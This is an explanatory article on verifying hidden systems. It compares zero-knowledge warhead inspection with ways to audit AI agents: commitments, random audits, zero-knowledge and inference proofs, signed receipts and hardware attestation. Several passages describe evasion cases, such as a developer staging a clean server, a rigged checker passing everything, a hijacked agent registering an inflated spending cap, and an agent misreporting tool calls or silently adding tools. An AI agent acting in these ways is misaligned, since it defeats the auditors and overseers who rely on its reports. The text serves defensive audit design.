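| 26 | 13% | 1.8% | 0.2% | below 0.01% |

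Repetition also makes a false accusation against an honest host more likely. If 5% of genuine items fail by chance, a batch of ten genuine items passes a round without an alarm only 60% of the time. The inspector would therefore retest any flagged item before drawing conclusions.

### Cubes of steel and aluminium

Philippe and colleagues tried the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. They arranged two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under an aluminium hood in place of a warhead, and set a row of seven bubble detectors behind them. They preloaded the detectors to match the reference pattern, then tested an identical pattern and four altered ones, with ten runs per test. The ten runs together would have produced about 1,191 bubbles per detector with no item in the beam.

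Each test yielded a P value, the probability that a genuine item's counts would by chance alone differ from 1,191 by at least the observed amount.

| Pattern tested | P value |
|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 0.474 |
| Left and right sides swapped | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added or removed | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ or less |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 0.013 |

The identical pattern looked like noise, as it should have, and three of the four fakes were unmistakable. If the two sides had agreed to reject anything below 0.05, they would have rejected the fourth, but it would have passed with a cut-off of 0.01. Philippe and colleagues suggest a tighter criterion or repeated testing for results of this size. A tighter criterion would have to flag more items for a retest, since a lower cut-off lets this fake through.

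The experiment shows that preloading works with real neutrons and detectors, but it used only one angle and one neutron energy, and no nuclear material. The researchers tested every pattern against the reference's own preload, so they measured how well the detectors reveal a mismatch. They did not test a host trying to cheat an inspector who chooses at random.

### Isotopes and the MIT alternative

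Fast neutrons distinguish poorly between isotopes, so a fake with the right shape but made of reactor-grade instead of weapons-grade plutonium might produce almost the same image as a real warhead. The Princeton researchers propose using a second beam of slower neutrons to detect such a fake. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015), a set of slides, presents simulations in which such a beam distinguishes a plutonium ball containing 93.7% plutonium-239 from one containing 81.2%.

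A group at MIT designed a method based on isotopes instead. It sends high-energy photons through the item. Each isotope absorbs photons at particular energies, so a warhead with more uranium-238, for example, lets fewer photons through at uranium-238's energies. The remaining photons strike a foil whose make-up only the host knows, and the foil re-emits some of them towards the detectors. The inspector compares the resulting spectrum with one from a reference warhead measured through the same foil, but can't tell whether a weak signal comes from a thick warhead or a thin foil.

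In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, the MIT group used depleted uranium in plastic as the genuine item and lead as the fake. The fakes differed from the reference by 7.9 to 10.7 standard deviations, or by 4.6 when only half the uranium was missing. A genuine item measured again the next day differed by 1.7, below the alarm threshold of 3.

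This method provides weaker secrecy. The inspector sees a whole spectrum, so the method isn't zero-knowledge, as the group acknowledges. An inspector might use several peaks to set up enough equations to solve for the warhead's thickness. The host can add plates of undisclosed thickness in front of the item, and the inspector could then calculate only an upper limit. Real warheads are much thicker than the test items. The group estimates that a purpose-built facility costing about $5 million would need 15 to 20 minutes per view for one uranium design and about five hours for the most difficult plutonium design.

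In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) replaced the photons with slow neutrons, which particular isotopes also absorb at particular energies. Using molybdenum and tungsten as stand-ins, they detected fakes with the wrong mixture in about five minutes. They also detected a box that matched the reference cylinder from the front by measuring it at 45 and 90 degrees. The host changes the secret filter for each angle so that the inspector can't combine the views to work out the shape. However, conventional explosives stop most slow neutrons, so the host would have to remove a warhead's plutonium core before the test. Kowitt and colleagues later extended this line of work with their analog circuit, and they report that researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy have also built on this line of work.

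### Ten identical empty containers

In September 2014, Sandia National Laboratories, which developed TRIS, brought together specialists in radiation detection, cryptography and arms control to examine the Princeton protocol. Their findings appear in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015).

The panel's most serious objection is that the protocol proves only that the items are alike, so they could all be empty containers. An empty container barely affects the beam, so a host with ten of them could preload none of its detectors and get a flat image in every round, however the inspector assigned them.

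At least one item must therefore be a warhead that the inspector already has reason to trust. It must also be present at every inspection, because the risk that the inspector will put a falsified preload behind it deters the host from cheating. A template system like TRIS needs only a stored measurement, but here the two sides would have to guard a sealed warhead between inspections, perhaps for years. The panel left as a research question whether a protocol could compare today's items with the reference as it was when the inspectors accepted it. The MIT method may come closer to this, since the inspector can keep the reference's encrypted spectrum, but the two sides then have to guard the foil and keep the beam steady.

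Inspectors need a genuine warhead to use as the reference, as those in the UK–Norway exercises also found. In the usual solution, which Engel and Danagoulian describe, inspectors arrive unannounced at a missile base and pick a weapon at random. Both sides then escort it under seal to a controlled facility for disassembly, where nobody can add or remove objects. A warhead on a working missile is probably real, because the state is relying on it.

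An inspector could still suspect that the host had planted a fake there in advance. The Sandia panel suggested picking several warheads from a large missile field and testing whether they match each other. If half the missiles carried identical fakes, the chance that five random picks were all fake would be about 3%, and a mixture of real and fake warheads would fail the comparison. A host could defeat this test only by putting fakes on most of its missiles, giving up much of its deterrent. The MIT group considers the question open and says a full answer requires classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile. Such inspections would also need a new agreement, since New START, which limited the deployed strategic weapons of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026.

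Even a perfect reference would not help inspectors find warheads the host never declares. Glaser and Goldston call that problem very important but do not address it.

### What a failed test gives away

A flat image reveals nothing about the warhead's design, but an uneven one exposes part of the preload and therefore part of the design, which gives the host a reason not to cheat. John Finney of University College London told Physics World that it is a "nice twist" that tampering with the preloads could leak the host's own secrets.

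Even an honest host can leak information by accident, though. Marleau and colleagues note that if an item is slightly out of position, its edges appear in the image, and if the beam never comes on, the inspector sees the entire preload. Smaller errors can leak information gradually over many inspections. Suppose a detector always ends up 1% too high, at 1,203 bubbles instead of 1,191. In a single inspection, random variation of about 35 would hide the extra 12. Over 100 inspections, the variation in the average shrinks to about 3.5, and the extra 12 becomes detectable. Errors of this size are realistic, since a simplified calculation in the 2016 experiment made the preloads wrong by up to 2%.

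The panel also wanted the inspector to be able to bring a known fake to show that the equipment can reject one. Otherwise, the inspector would have little evidence that the equipment was measuring anything. But a rejection, unlike a match, leaks information about the real warhead.

One remedy is to shuffle the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles. The inspector would see that some counts were wrong without learning which parts of the warhead they came from. Glaser and colleagues suggested this in 2013. The panel proposed something similar but was unsure whether the spread of the counts alone might still reveal something about the warhead.

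Another remedy is to let the host check the detectors before the inspector sees them. The panel objected that a host free to withhold bad results would undo the benefit of the inspector's random choice. Glaser and Goldston answer this objection with a physical commitment. After the exposure, someone photographs the detectors without looking at them and leaves the film undeveloped. The host checks the detectors in private and, if they reveal nothing, hands them over. The inspector then compares them with the developed film to make sure the host hasn't altered them.

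The film prevents the host from changing a result, but the inspection also needs a rule for results that the host refuses to release. With two items, a cheating host that could discard bad results and try again would get at least one clean result in four attempts 94% of the time. A withheld result should therefore count as a failed round, and too many of them should end the inspection. The slides describe a second scheme, in which the host examines only its own share of the detectors and the inspector reads the rest. This works only if the host cannot influence how the detectors are divided, because a host that had removed one piece of a warhead could otherwise take the detectors behind the gap as its own share.

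### The cost of another round

Cryptographers can repeat a digital test thousands of times, but the panel estimated that a single warhead measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours. It doubted that inspectors could make many more than a few dozen measurements per item.

Testing many warheads together requires fewer exposures than testing each one separately. Philippe, Barak and Glaser, in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, give the example of 25 items and a reference, where a host that hides one fake has a 96% chance of being caught in a single round. For nine warheads, if the detectors never miss a mismatch, comparing each warhead separately with the reference takes seven rounds per warhead to reach 99% confidence. With two exposures per round, that is 126 exposures in all. Testing all nine and the reference together takes two rounds, or 20 exposures. This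 largely answers the complaint about the burden of testing for big batches, but it doesn't help when a host has only one or two warheads to dismantle.

According to the panel, another difference from cryptography is that treaty partners usually want a result that will also convince other countries. Bob knows that he chose at random, but a stranger who reads his notes can't rule out that he and Alice agreed on the choices beforehand. In cryptography this is often welcome, because Bob can't use his notes to convince anyone else.

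Despite these doubts, Marleau and colleagues thought highly of letting the inspector choose late. This works with any instrument that responds to the relevant properties of a warhead, and it gives the inspector some confidence even when the host owns the equipment and runs the measurement.

### The same comparison for agents

Comparing software avoids most of the physical difficulty. A computer can hash two configuration files with the same secret random value and check in microseconds whether they match, without noise or a neutron beam. Repeating the comparison takes almost no time or computing power, so it doesn't require clever batching. The hashes still have to come from a machine that the auditor trusts, and the parties still have to agree on what counts as "the same". Panda (2026) argues in *Trust, but P(verify)* that AI verification can learn from the nuclear experience, and lists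 tedious but critical definitions among the lessons.

The reference problem remains. If the developer of the purchasing agent serves 200 customers and all 200 configurations have the same hash, OrderWatch could still be an empty program in every one, just as ten matching containers could all be empty. Someone has to examine one copy and find it sound.

That is easier than it is for warheads, because an auditor can read a configuration under a confidentiality agreement, while an inspector may never look inside a warhead. The auditor can also keep the approved hash for years without guards or seals, which allows the comparison over time that the Sandia panel was looking for. But being in service is weaker evidence of authenticity for software than for warheads, because a developer can load the approved version onto a server seconds before the auditor connects.

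Choosing what to check at random and at the last moment makes it harder for the developer to stage an inspection. The developer first commits to the configuration it runs for each of the 200 customers. The auditor then draws a customer, an hour and a set of test orders, and immediately checks that customer's server. If the developer has prepared only one clean server for visitors, the auditor has a 1 in 200 chance of drawing it. If the draw uses a public source of random numbers, outsiders can also confirm that the auditor and the developer did not arrange it between them.

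Letting the inspector choose which detector goes with which item works less well when adapted to AI audits. In the warhead protocol, a rigged preload produces the wrong count when the inspector puts it behind the genuine reference. But a rigged checking program can print "PASS" for every file, including the reference, so the auditor still needs test files that should fail, equivalent to the known fake that the Sandia panel wanted.

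An honest developer may still have to reveal some of its secrets if a comparison fails. The hash shows only that two files differ, but the auditor will want to know why. If the developer has corrected a typo in the prompt, it may have to show the changed lines, revealing part of its negotiating instructions. Comparing the file part by part would show that only the prompt had changed, which reveals less than the lines themselves but doesn't prove that the change was harmless. Accidental failures should be rare, because the developer can run the comparison privately beforehand as often as it likes.

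Tests of the running agent are riskier. If a fraudulent invoice gets past OrderWatch during an audit, the auditor and anyone who obtains the auditor's notes could use it until the developer fixes the fault.

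## Zero-knowledge proofs about an agent's configuration

With an information barrier, the developer and the auditor both rely on one laptop, and each worries that the other may have tampered with it. A zero-knowledge proof needs no shared machine. The developer runs the check on its own computer and produces a short file, the proof, which the auditor verifies on theirs. If the committed configuration breaks the rule, the developer has no practical way to make a proof that passes, even by tampering with its own machine.

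Both sides first agree on a rule P, a small program that takes a configuration and returns true or false. The developer publishes a commitment C to its configuration and then proves this statement:

The developer knows m and r such that H(m, r) = C and P(m) is true.

As before, m is the configuration and r is the secret random value. For the purchasing agent, P could be the test that the checking program ran on the laptop.

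The developer has to prove that it knows a file that obeys the rule and hashes to C. Proving only that such a file exists would be worthless. There are unlimited possible files but a limited number of 256-bit hashes, so some file that obeys the rule almost certainly hashes to C even when the developer's own file breaks it, though nobody, including the developer, can find that file.

### The $500 rule as arithmetic

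Proof systems work on equations, so "the threshold is at most $500" has to become a set of equations. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built such a check for a trading firm, where one agent proves to another that a client's order is within a cap without revealing the amount. The same steps work for the purchasing agent's threshold, v = 350:

1. The developer commits to v in a form that allows arithmetic, called a Pedersen commitment: C_v = v·G + r·K. G and K are fixed public points on an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together, and r is random.
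2. The auditor computes a commitment to the margin, d = 500 − v, without knowing v. It is C_d = 500·G − C_v.
3. The developer writes v as nine binary digits, 101011110, commits to each digit, and proves that each digit b satisfies b × (b − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 do. The auditor checks that the digit commitments, multiplied by 1, 2, 4 and so on, add up to C_v.
4. The developer does the same for the margin of 150, which is 010010110.

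Together these steps show that v lies between 0 and 500. Both sets of digits are necessary because the arithmetic wraps around, like a clock with about 2²⁵² hours. If the threshold were $5,000, the margin would be −4,500, which wraps around to a number too large for nine binary digits, so step 4 would fail. But a threshold one short of a full turn would give a margin of 501, which does fit, so step 3 is needed to rule it out.

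The developer also has to prove facts about hidden digits without revealing them. These proofs build on Claus Schnorr's protocol for proving knowledge of a secret exponent. Gopalakrishna gives an example with small numbers, in which every result is the remainder after division by 23. The prover's secret is 7, and the public value is 13, the remainder of 2⁷.

1. The prover picks a random number, 3, and sends 2³ = 8.
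2. The verifier sends a random challenge, 5.
3. The prover replies with 3 + 5 × 7 = 38, which counts as 5 because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here.
4. The verifier checks that 2⁵ equals 8 × 13⁵. Both leave 9.

Someone who doesn't know the secret can prepare an answer to only one challenge, because anyone able to answer two different challenges after the same first message could calculate the secret from the two replies. With 11 possible challenges, a cheat succeeds one time in 11, and real systems use so many that guessing almost never works. The verifier learns nothing about the secret, because anyone can produce a convincing-looking record by choosing the challenge and reply, then working out a first message that fits them.

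The developer can derive the challenge from a hash of the statement and the messages so far, so the auditor doesn't have to be online to send it. The developer can't predict the hash before fixing those messages. The whole exchange then becomes a single file.

Proving each digit separately is slow. At 32 digits, Gopalakrishna's version took 749 milliseconds and produced a 28.3-kilobyte proof. Bulletproofs, a method that compresses all the digits into one argument, took 6.2 milliseconds to prove and 1.0 millisecond to verify on one virtual processor, with a 608-byte proof. Those figures are for one range, and a cap needs two. By the same size formula, a combined proof of both ranges would be 672 bytes, and it would take about twice as long to make.

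The purchasing agent's developer could replace the number 350 in the approval leaf of its Merkle tree with C_v. When the developer opens the leaf, the auditor sees the commitment, checks the proof and learns that the threshold is no higher than $500. The other two claims are easier to translate. If the four permitted tools have the code numbers a₁ to a₄, every code number t on the agent's tool list must satisfy (t − a₁)(t − a₂)(t − a₃)(t − a₄) = 0. The monitor's code number must equal OrderWatch's.

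Anyone who has the proof file can verify it, now or years later, which helps an auditor who has to convince a regulator. For developers who don't want their proofs to circulate, Zhou describes a proof that convinces only one chosen auditor. It shows that an agent's output closely matches the output from a replay of the same run, without revealing either text, and takes roughly 0.17 seconds to generate.

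### From a rule to a short proof

To prove the whole statement at once, including H(m, r) = C, developers use a zk-SNARK, short for "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". "Succinct" means that the proof stays small and quick to check even when the computation is large. In outline, many systems work like this:

1. An engineer translates the rule into a circuit, a list of additions and multiplications that hold only if the rule does.
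2. A setup step produces one key for making proofs and another for checking them.
3. The developer runs the circuit on m and r and records every intermediate value.
4. Its software encodes the record as polynomials, masks them with random values and commits to them.
5. A hash of those commitments picks a random point, and the developer reveals the polynomials' values there.
6. The auditor checks that the values match the commitments and satisfy the circuit's equations at that point.

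Checking the equations at one random point is enough because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the developer's record contains a false step and the polynomials have degree one million, the equations hold at no more than a million of about 2²⁵⁴ possible points. The chance of picking one of those points is roughly 1 in 2²³⁴, so the auditor doesn't have to repeat the computation.

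### What the auditor still has to assume

Someone with a large quantum computer could forge Bulletproofs and the most compact SNARKs, because both depend on problems that such a computer could solve. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) accepts that risk for audits that matter for five to ten years. For longer-lived evidence, it suggests STARKs, which rely only on hash functions but have larger proofs.

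Some systems also need an honest setup. In Groth16, a SNARK popular for its small proofs, the setup fixes the random point in advance and hides it inside the keys. Anyone who learns the point can build a false record that passes the check only at that point. To prevent this, several people usually hold a ceremony in which each contributes randomness and then deletes it. The point stays secret if at least one of them is honest. An auditor should reject proofs from a setup that the developer ran alone, or insist on Bulletproofs or a STARK, whose setups involve no secret.

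Methodical auditors worry most about the translation into a circuit, because the mathematics can't reveal a mistake in it. In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) warn that a valid proof can support a wrong decision if the circuit doesn't match the intended policy. They had to correct the policy check in their own prototype between versions, and nobody independent has audited its circuit. A file with two threshold lines would also cause trouble here, so committing to a fixed list of fields is safer than committing to the text of a file.

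Such mistakes can be subtle. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that an equation can hold in wrap-around arithmetic but fail for ordinary whole numbers, which lets a prover change the computation and still pass. Machine-checked proofs can help. FlashProve, Anthropic's system for proving what a language model computed, includes them for its protocol's soundness and secrecy. But Solberg notes that these proofs don't cover the programs that run the protocol, which have only been tested.

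### Proofs that one action is allowed

Besides proving that the configuration file contains a rule, the developer can prove before each action that the action satisfies the rule. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández built a prototype in which a gateway, a program that guards a protected system, requires such a proof before the agent can act. The gateway receives the agent's identifier, a hash of its plan, a single-use number and the time. The agent's secret key, its permissions and the plan itself stay private. The circuit checks that the agent holds the key behind the identifier, that the plan matches the hash, and that the plan and permissions satisfy the policy.

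The circuit has only 531 equations. Making a proof took 352 milliseconds and checking it took 309, both including the time to start the software. The proof was 805 bytes. The gateway records used numbers so that nobody can reuse a proof. The prototype doesn't yet tie a proof to a particular version of the policy, so a company that tightened its rules would have to stop the gateway from accepting proofs made under the old ones.

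Gopalakrishna's gateway ties each proof to a policy version and a specific order. The company's policy team signs every rule in a registry. Without this signing requirement, a hijacked agent could register a $2 billion cap and truthfully prove that it had obeyed it. In the demonstration, the gateway approved a $7.35 million order under a $10 million cap without access to the amount. An honest prover did not produce a proof for a $12.5 million order, and attempts to forge, alter or reuse proofs all failed. Gopalakrishna designed both the system and the attacks, so they test the code only against known dangers.

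In the purchasing example, an auditor's gateway could let a $480 payment through without the auditor learning what the customer pays for toner. The volume of checks would still reveal when the customer is buying more, such as at the end of the quarter.

Proof that an agent had permission to act also doesn't show what it then did. An agent could obtain approval for one payment and then make another, or the finance manager could withdraw consent between the check and the transfer. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández regard this gap as structural, because the circuit runs before the action and can't constrain what follows. The bank could close part of the gap by refusing any transfer whose details don't match the hash in the approved proof, but only if every possible way of moving the money goes through that check.

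### Proving what a model computed

None of the purchasing agent's three claims requires a proof about its language model. The approval rule, the tool list and the monitor all act on the model's output, however it was produced. A developer would need a proof of inference, which shows that a particular model produced a particular output, to prove, for example, that vendor-model-4.2 wrote an order or that OrderWatch gave it a score of 0.31. Such proofs take more resources as the computation grows.

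Zero-knowledge proofs are already fast for small models. Scaramuzza and colleagues built ZKMLOps, a framework for running these audits routinely. In their main example, a bank proves that a credit score came from its approved model without revealing the model or the applicant's data. The setup hashes the circuit, the model's weights and its lookup tables together, and every proof refers to that hash, so any update to the model invalidates earlier proofs. For a credit model with 7,800 parameters, a proof took 739 milliseconds to make and 151 milliseconds to check.

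The tests also covered image classifiers with 415,000 to 3.5 million parameters, which all took just under eight seconds because the software had padded every circuit to the same size. If OrderWatch is a classifier of that kind, its developer could prove the score of any order an auditor questions.

Proving a model's answer is still far slower than running the model. The framework's simplest model takes 4.7 microseconds to give an answer, and proving it takes about 0.6 seconds, more than 100,000 times as long. Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend full proofs for audits on demand, where an auditor asks about one decision and may recheck the evidence months later. For a continuous stream of decisions, they suggest proving a random sample. Proving one decision in a thousand reduces the average proving time to about 1.5 milliseconds per decision.

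Language models are far larger, and until recently they seemed too large for such proofs. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, needed nearly 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. *VET Your Agent* (December 2025) still described succinct proofs as suitable for an agent's local tools and smaller models, but not for the language model at its core. Several systems from 2026 have made that assessment outdated.

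*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved complete outputs of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, at about 174 tokens (words or parts of words) a minute, and of Google's Gemma 3 at 86. Solberg's Sable proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. That is 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs about 6.4 cents, a delay and price that a buyer of office laptops could easily accept.

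Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, though. Each one reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would expose secret weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve does hide the weights, and it can handle the 400.7-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. According to *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method, FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt. Batching cuts this to about nine seconds per prompt, based on the throughput Solberg reports. By default the proof covers only one token. An optional check covers a whole reply but applies a looser standard.

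*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to prove an agent's entire run, including its tool calls. Earlier systems proved each token separately. zkAgent runs the finished transcript through the model once and proves that single pass, which is possible because each token depends only on the ones before it. To show that a tool's result is genuine, the system adds a proof that the data arrived over an encrypted connection from a particular website, or that a particular program produced it. With GPT-2 and a 512-token transcript, proving took 0.40 seconds per token, 767 times faster than the previous best system. A run of a coding assistant took 99.74 seconds to prove and 0.28 seconds to check.

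| What the developer proves | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit number is in range (Gopalakrishna) | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms | 608 bytes |
| One request satisfies a policy (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández) | 352 ms | 309 ms | 805 bytes |
| Output of a credit model, 7,800 parameters (Scaramuzza and colleagues) | 739 ms | 151 ms | 20.8 KB |
| 4,096 tokens, 32 billion parameters, not zero-knowledge (Solberg) | 92.5 s | 19 s | 134.8 MiB |
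| One token after a 1,024-token prompt, 400.7 billion parameters (FlashProve) | 58.8 s | about 21 s | about 18.8 MB |

Language models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding varies with the hardware and the number of requests in a batch. The large-model systems, Sable and FlashProve, instead prove the computation of a version of the model rebuilt in whole numbers. Sable's version scores close to the original on two benchmarks for the models tested, but its most likely next token matches the original's 86.3% of the time on a standard text. The developer therefore has to serve customers the whole-number version for the proof to apply to the answers they receive.

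In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this by proving claims about the model as it actually runs. The provider commits to its weights, hidden prompts and rule for choosing tokens. The proof covers a random sample of the calculations, with an allowance for rounding. For the purchasing agent, this could show that a reply came from version 17 of the prompt without revealing the prompt. But at the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% raises the number of sampled checks from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by 6.6. The proof that the fastest version reveals no secret information is also unfinished.

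### A valid proof about a false file

Like a bare commitment, a zero-knowledge proof doesn't stop the developer from running the agent from a different file. The proof shows that a statement is true of the committed value, but not that the value came from the claimed system. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap and considers it a more serious limit than the computation that proving requires.

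Scaramuzza and colleagues call the same weakness in deployed models the deployment integrity gap. They compare it to the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which cars ran cleaner in tests than on the road. ZKMLOps isn't designed to solve it, and they recommend combining the proofs with evidence about the running service.

One remedy is for the source of a value to sign it. A bank could sign the amount of each payment, and the developer could then prove that the signed amount was below the cap. This doesn't work for the approval threshold, whose only source is the developer's server. In that case, a trusted execution environment could attest to the program that read the value. Gopalakrishna ties such an attestation to the proof in both directions, so that nobody can pair a valid proof with an attestation from another machine. He has tested the design only with a simulated attestation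 authority, which provides no security. Even with real hardware, the attested program could receive a false file unless it has its own encrypted connection to the system that holds the real one.

### Bad decisions and signed receipts

Basu (2026) raises a different objection in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*. A proof of inference shows that the model ran correctly, but a correctly run model can still give a wrong answer. For example, the purchasing agent might misread a quote and order 400 laptops instead of 40, and the proof would still be valid.

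That is a good argument against treating a proof of inference as a mark of quality, but a much weaker one against proofs about permissions. A company sets an approval threshold to limit the damage from bad decisions, and the threshold applies whether or not the agent is right. The argument still applies to any rule that calls for judgment. Gopalakrishna concedes that a question like whether a message is appropriate for a client doesn't reduce to equations.

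Basu proposes signed receipts as a less compute-intensive alternative. The software that runs the agent, rather than the model, carries out each tool call and signs a record of its input and output. A checker then compares the model's statements with the receipts. On a test set of 1,800 scenarios, most with deliberately inserted errors, the method caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 87.6% of misreported counts, and added less than 15 milliseconds per response.

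These receipts protect a user from a mistaken model, but not an auditor from a dishonest developer, who controls the software and therefore the signing key. As Song puts it, a receipt is a statement by the party under suspicion. Basu's scheme also signs and checks receipts with the same secret key, so an auditor who could check them could also forge them. Basu's other complaint, that zero-knowledge proofs are slow, matters for whole models but hardly matters for a spending cap that takes a few milliseconds to prove.

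Receipts are much stronger evidence when an outsider signs them. If the customer's bank signs a record of every payment, the auditor can check claim 1 against those records, without a zero-knowledge proof if they aren't confidential. They often are confidential, because they show which suppliers a customer uses and what it pays. In that case, the developer can keep the signed records private and prove in zero knowledge that they satisfy the rule.

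### When the check needs an outside answer

Signatures also matter in theory. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies checks that depend on an oracle, which is a source outside the computation, such as a doctor's judgment, a laboratory test or a web page. It proves that some of these checks can't be zero-knowledge, even if the verifier may spend far longer on the check than the original computation took. A weaker kind of privacy, in which the verifier may learn part of the secret but not all of it, is also impossible.

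Their argument uses a hypothetical table with a row for every possible drug molecule and a column for every laboratory test. A company claims that some molecule passes all the tests but keeps the molecule secret. A cheat could pick a row at random, invent a full set of passes for it, and otherwise behave exactly like an honest company. The verifier would receive the same messages as if the molecule had really passed. It could expose the cheat only by ordering a test on that molecule, which requires knowing which molecule it is. So any verifier that can catch the cheat must also learn an honest company's secret.

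The proof assumes the hardest case, in which test results are random and unrelated, so particular checks may still be possible. Debate, in which a second AI challenges the first, doesn't help. If the challenger knows the secret, it may reveal it to the judge. If it doesn't, the challenger and the judge together have the same limits as a single verifier.

This result does not apply to the $500 rule, because P(m) can be evaluated without outside questions. Chiesa and colleagues likewise distinguish their problem from audits that are ordinary computations, for which private verification already works. The result matters for a claim such as "the prompt does not steer customers towards suppliers that pay us commission". If only an expert can judge that claim, the expert has to see the prompt.

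Chiesa and colleagues also found a way around this impossibility. If the oracle signs each question together with its answer, the developer can keep both private and prove that it holds a set of validly signed answers that satisfy the check. Checking a signature is an ordinary computation, so the impossibility no longer applies, and the method works for every check of this kind. It requires trusting the signer, who sees the questions, to sign only honest answers and protect the key.

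An expert could therefore read the purchasing agent's prompt once, under a confidentiality agreement, and sign a verdict that refers to the developer's commitment. The developer could use that verdict in proofs for all its customers without showing them the prompt or the expert's report. Signed bank records would work similarly for payments. A valid signature shows that a record is genuine, but the developer could still leave out a payment that broke the rule, so the bank would also have to sign the number of payments made that month.

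## Hardware attestation of the running system

A zero-knowledge proof can be valid even if no server uses the file it describes. To confirm that a server uses the file, the auditor needs evidence from that server, which the developer controls. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can provide that evidence. The hardware isolates this area of the computer so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter its contents. The processor can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the code loaded there. For large computations, using a TEE takes far less computing than a zero-knowledge proof, but the reliability of the evidence depends on the security of the chip and the building that houses it.

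### From a loaded program to a signed report

Some TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, protect a single program in an area called an enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so developers can run existing software with few changes. All three encrypt the protected memory and keep the keys from the host's operating system and from the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves offer a similar service but rely on Amazon's hypervisor for isolation.

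Suppose the developer runs the purchasing agent in a TEE. An attestation then goes like this:

1. The server loads the agent's program into the protected area.
2. The hardware hashes the program's starting state. This hash is the program's measurement.
3. The auditor sends a fresh random number.
4. The program hands that number back to the hardware, along with any data of its own that it wants in the report.
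5. The hardware signs the measurement, the random number and the extra data with a key that software outside the TEE can't reach.
6. The auditor checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the signing key up to the chip maker's published root certificate.
7. The auditor compares the measurement with the value they expect.

The random number stops the developer from replaying an earlier report, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes. The certificates show that the signature came from a genuine chip.

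A measurement of the starting state doesn't cover a configuration file that the program reads later, so the program has to hash that file itself and put the result in the extra data. If the developer has already committed to its configuration, the program can take the file and the secret random value, recompute the commitment and report it. The auditor then knows that the approved program loaded the committed file, which neither a commitment nor a zero-knowledge proof could show on its own.

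The program must also report or refuse later changes. Zhou notes that an attested agent can still acquire tools silently. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) addresses this by comparing the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with approved versions just before each run. Its simulation makes the comparison in ordinary software, with no signed hardware report. That is enough for a company checking its own agents, but an outside auditor would have to trust the company to report the result truthfully.

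Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), outside the main processor's protected memory. To protect them there, NVIDIA's recent GPUs have a confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the GPU encrypts its link to the main processor and produces its own attestation report. The auditor has to check both this report and the main processor's, and so has to trust both NVIDIA and Intel.

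### What a hash of secret code leaves out

An auditor can check a measurement only if they know the expected value. For open-source software with a reproducible build, meaning that the same source always compiles to the same file, the auditor can compile the program and calculate that value. For secret software, the developer has to provide it.

Suppose the developer says the purchasing agent's measurement begins with 7f3a, and the measurement in the server's report also begins with 7f3a. The match shows that the server is running the program the developer specified, but that program could still skip OrderWatch on Fridays. In *Attestable Audit*, Imamura (2026) writes that a verifier in this position learns only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE". Imamura traces the point to a 2004 paper by Sadeghi and Stüble, who observed that a hash identifies a program but not its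 behavior. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) adds that a measurement indicates good code only when it can be traced to source that someone has audited and can rebuild.

Researchers have proposed three ways to tell outsiders something about the hashed software while keeping the agent secret. The developer can publish the control and hide everything else, run an agreed audit inside a TEE and release the result, or have a language model read the secret code inside the TEE and answer questions about it.

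### A public guardrail around a private agent

Jin and colleagues took the first approach with Proof-of-Guardrail. The developer publishes a wrapper program that includes the guardrail, and the TEE measures the two together. The wrapper then loads the private agent as secret data. A small server inside the wrapper is the agent's only route to a language model. It intercepts the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs, and applies the guardrail to them.

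When a user wants proof, the TEE signs a report containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the user's message and the agent's reply. The user can rebuild the wrapper from its public source, compute its measurement, hash the same message and reply, and compare both values with the report. Matching values show that this reply went through this guardrail, but reveal nothing about the agent's prompt.

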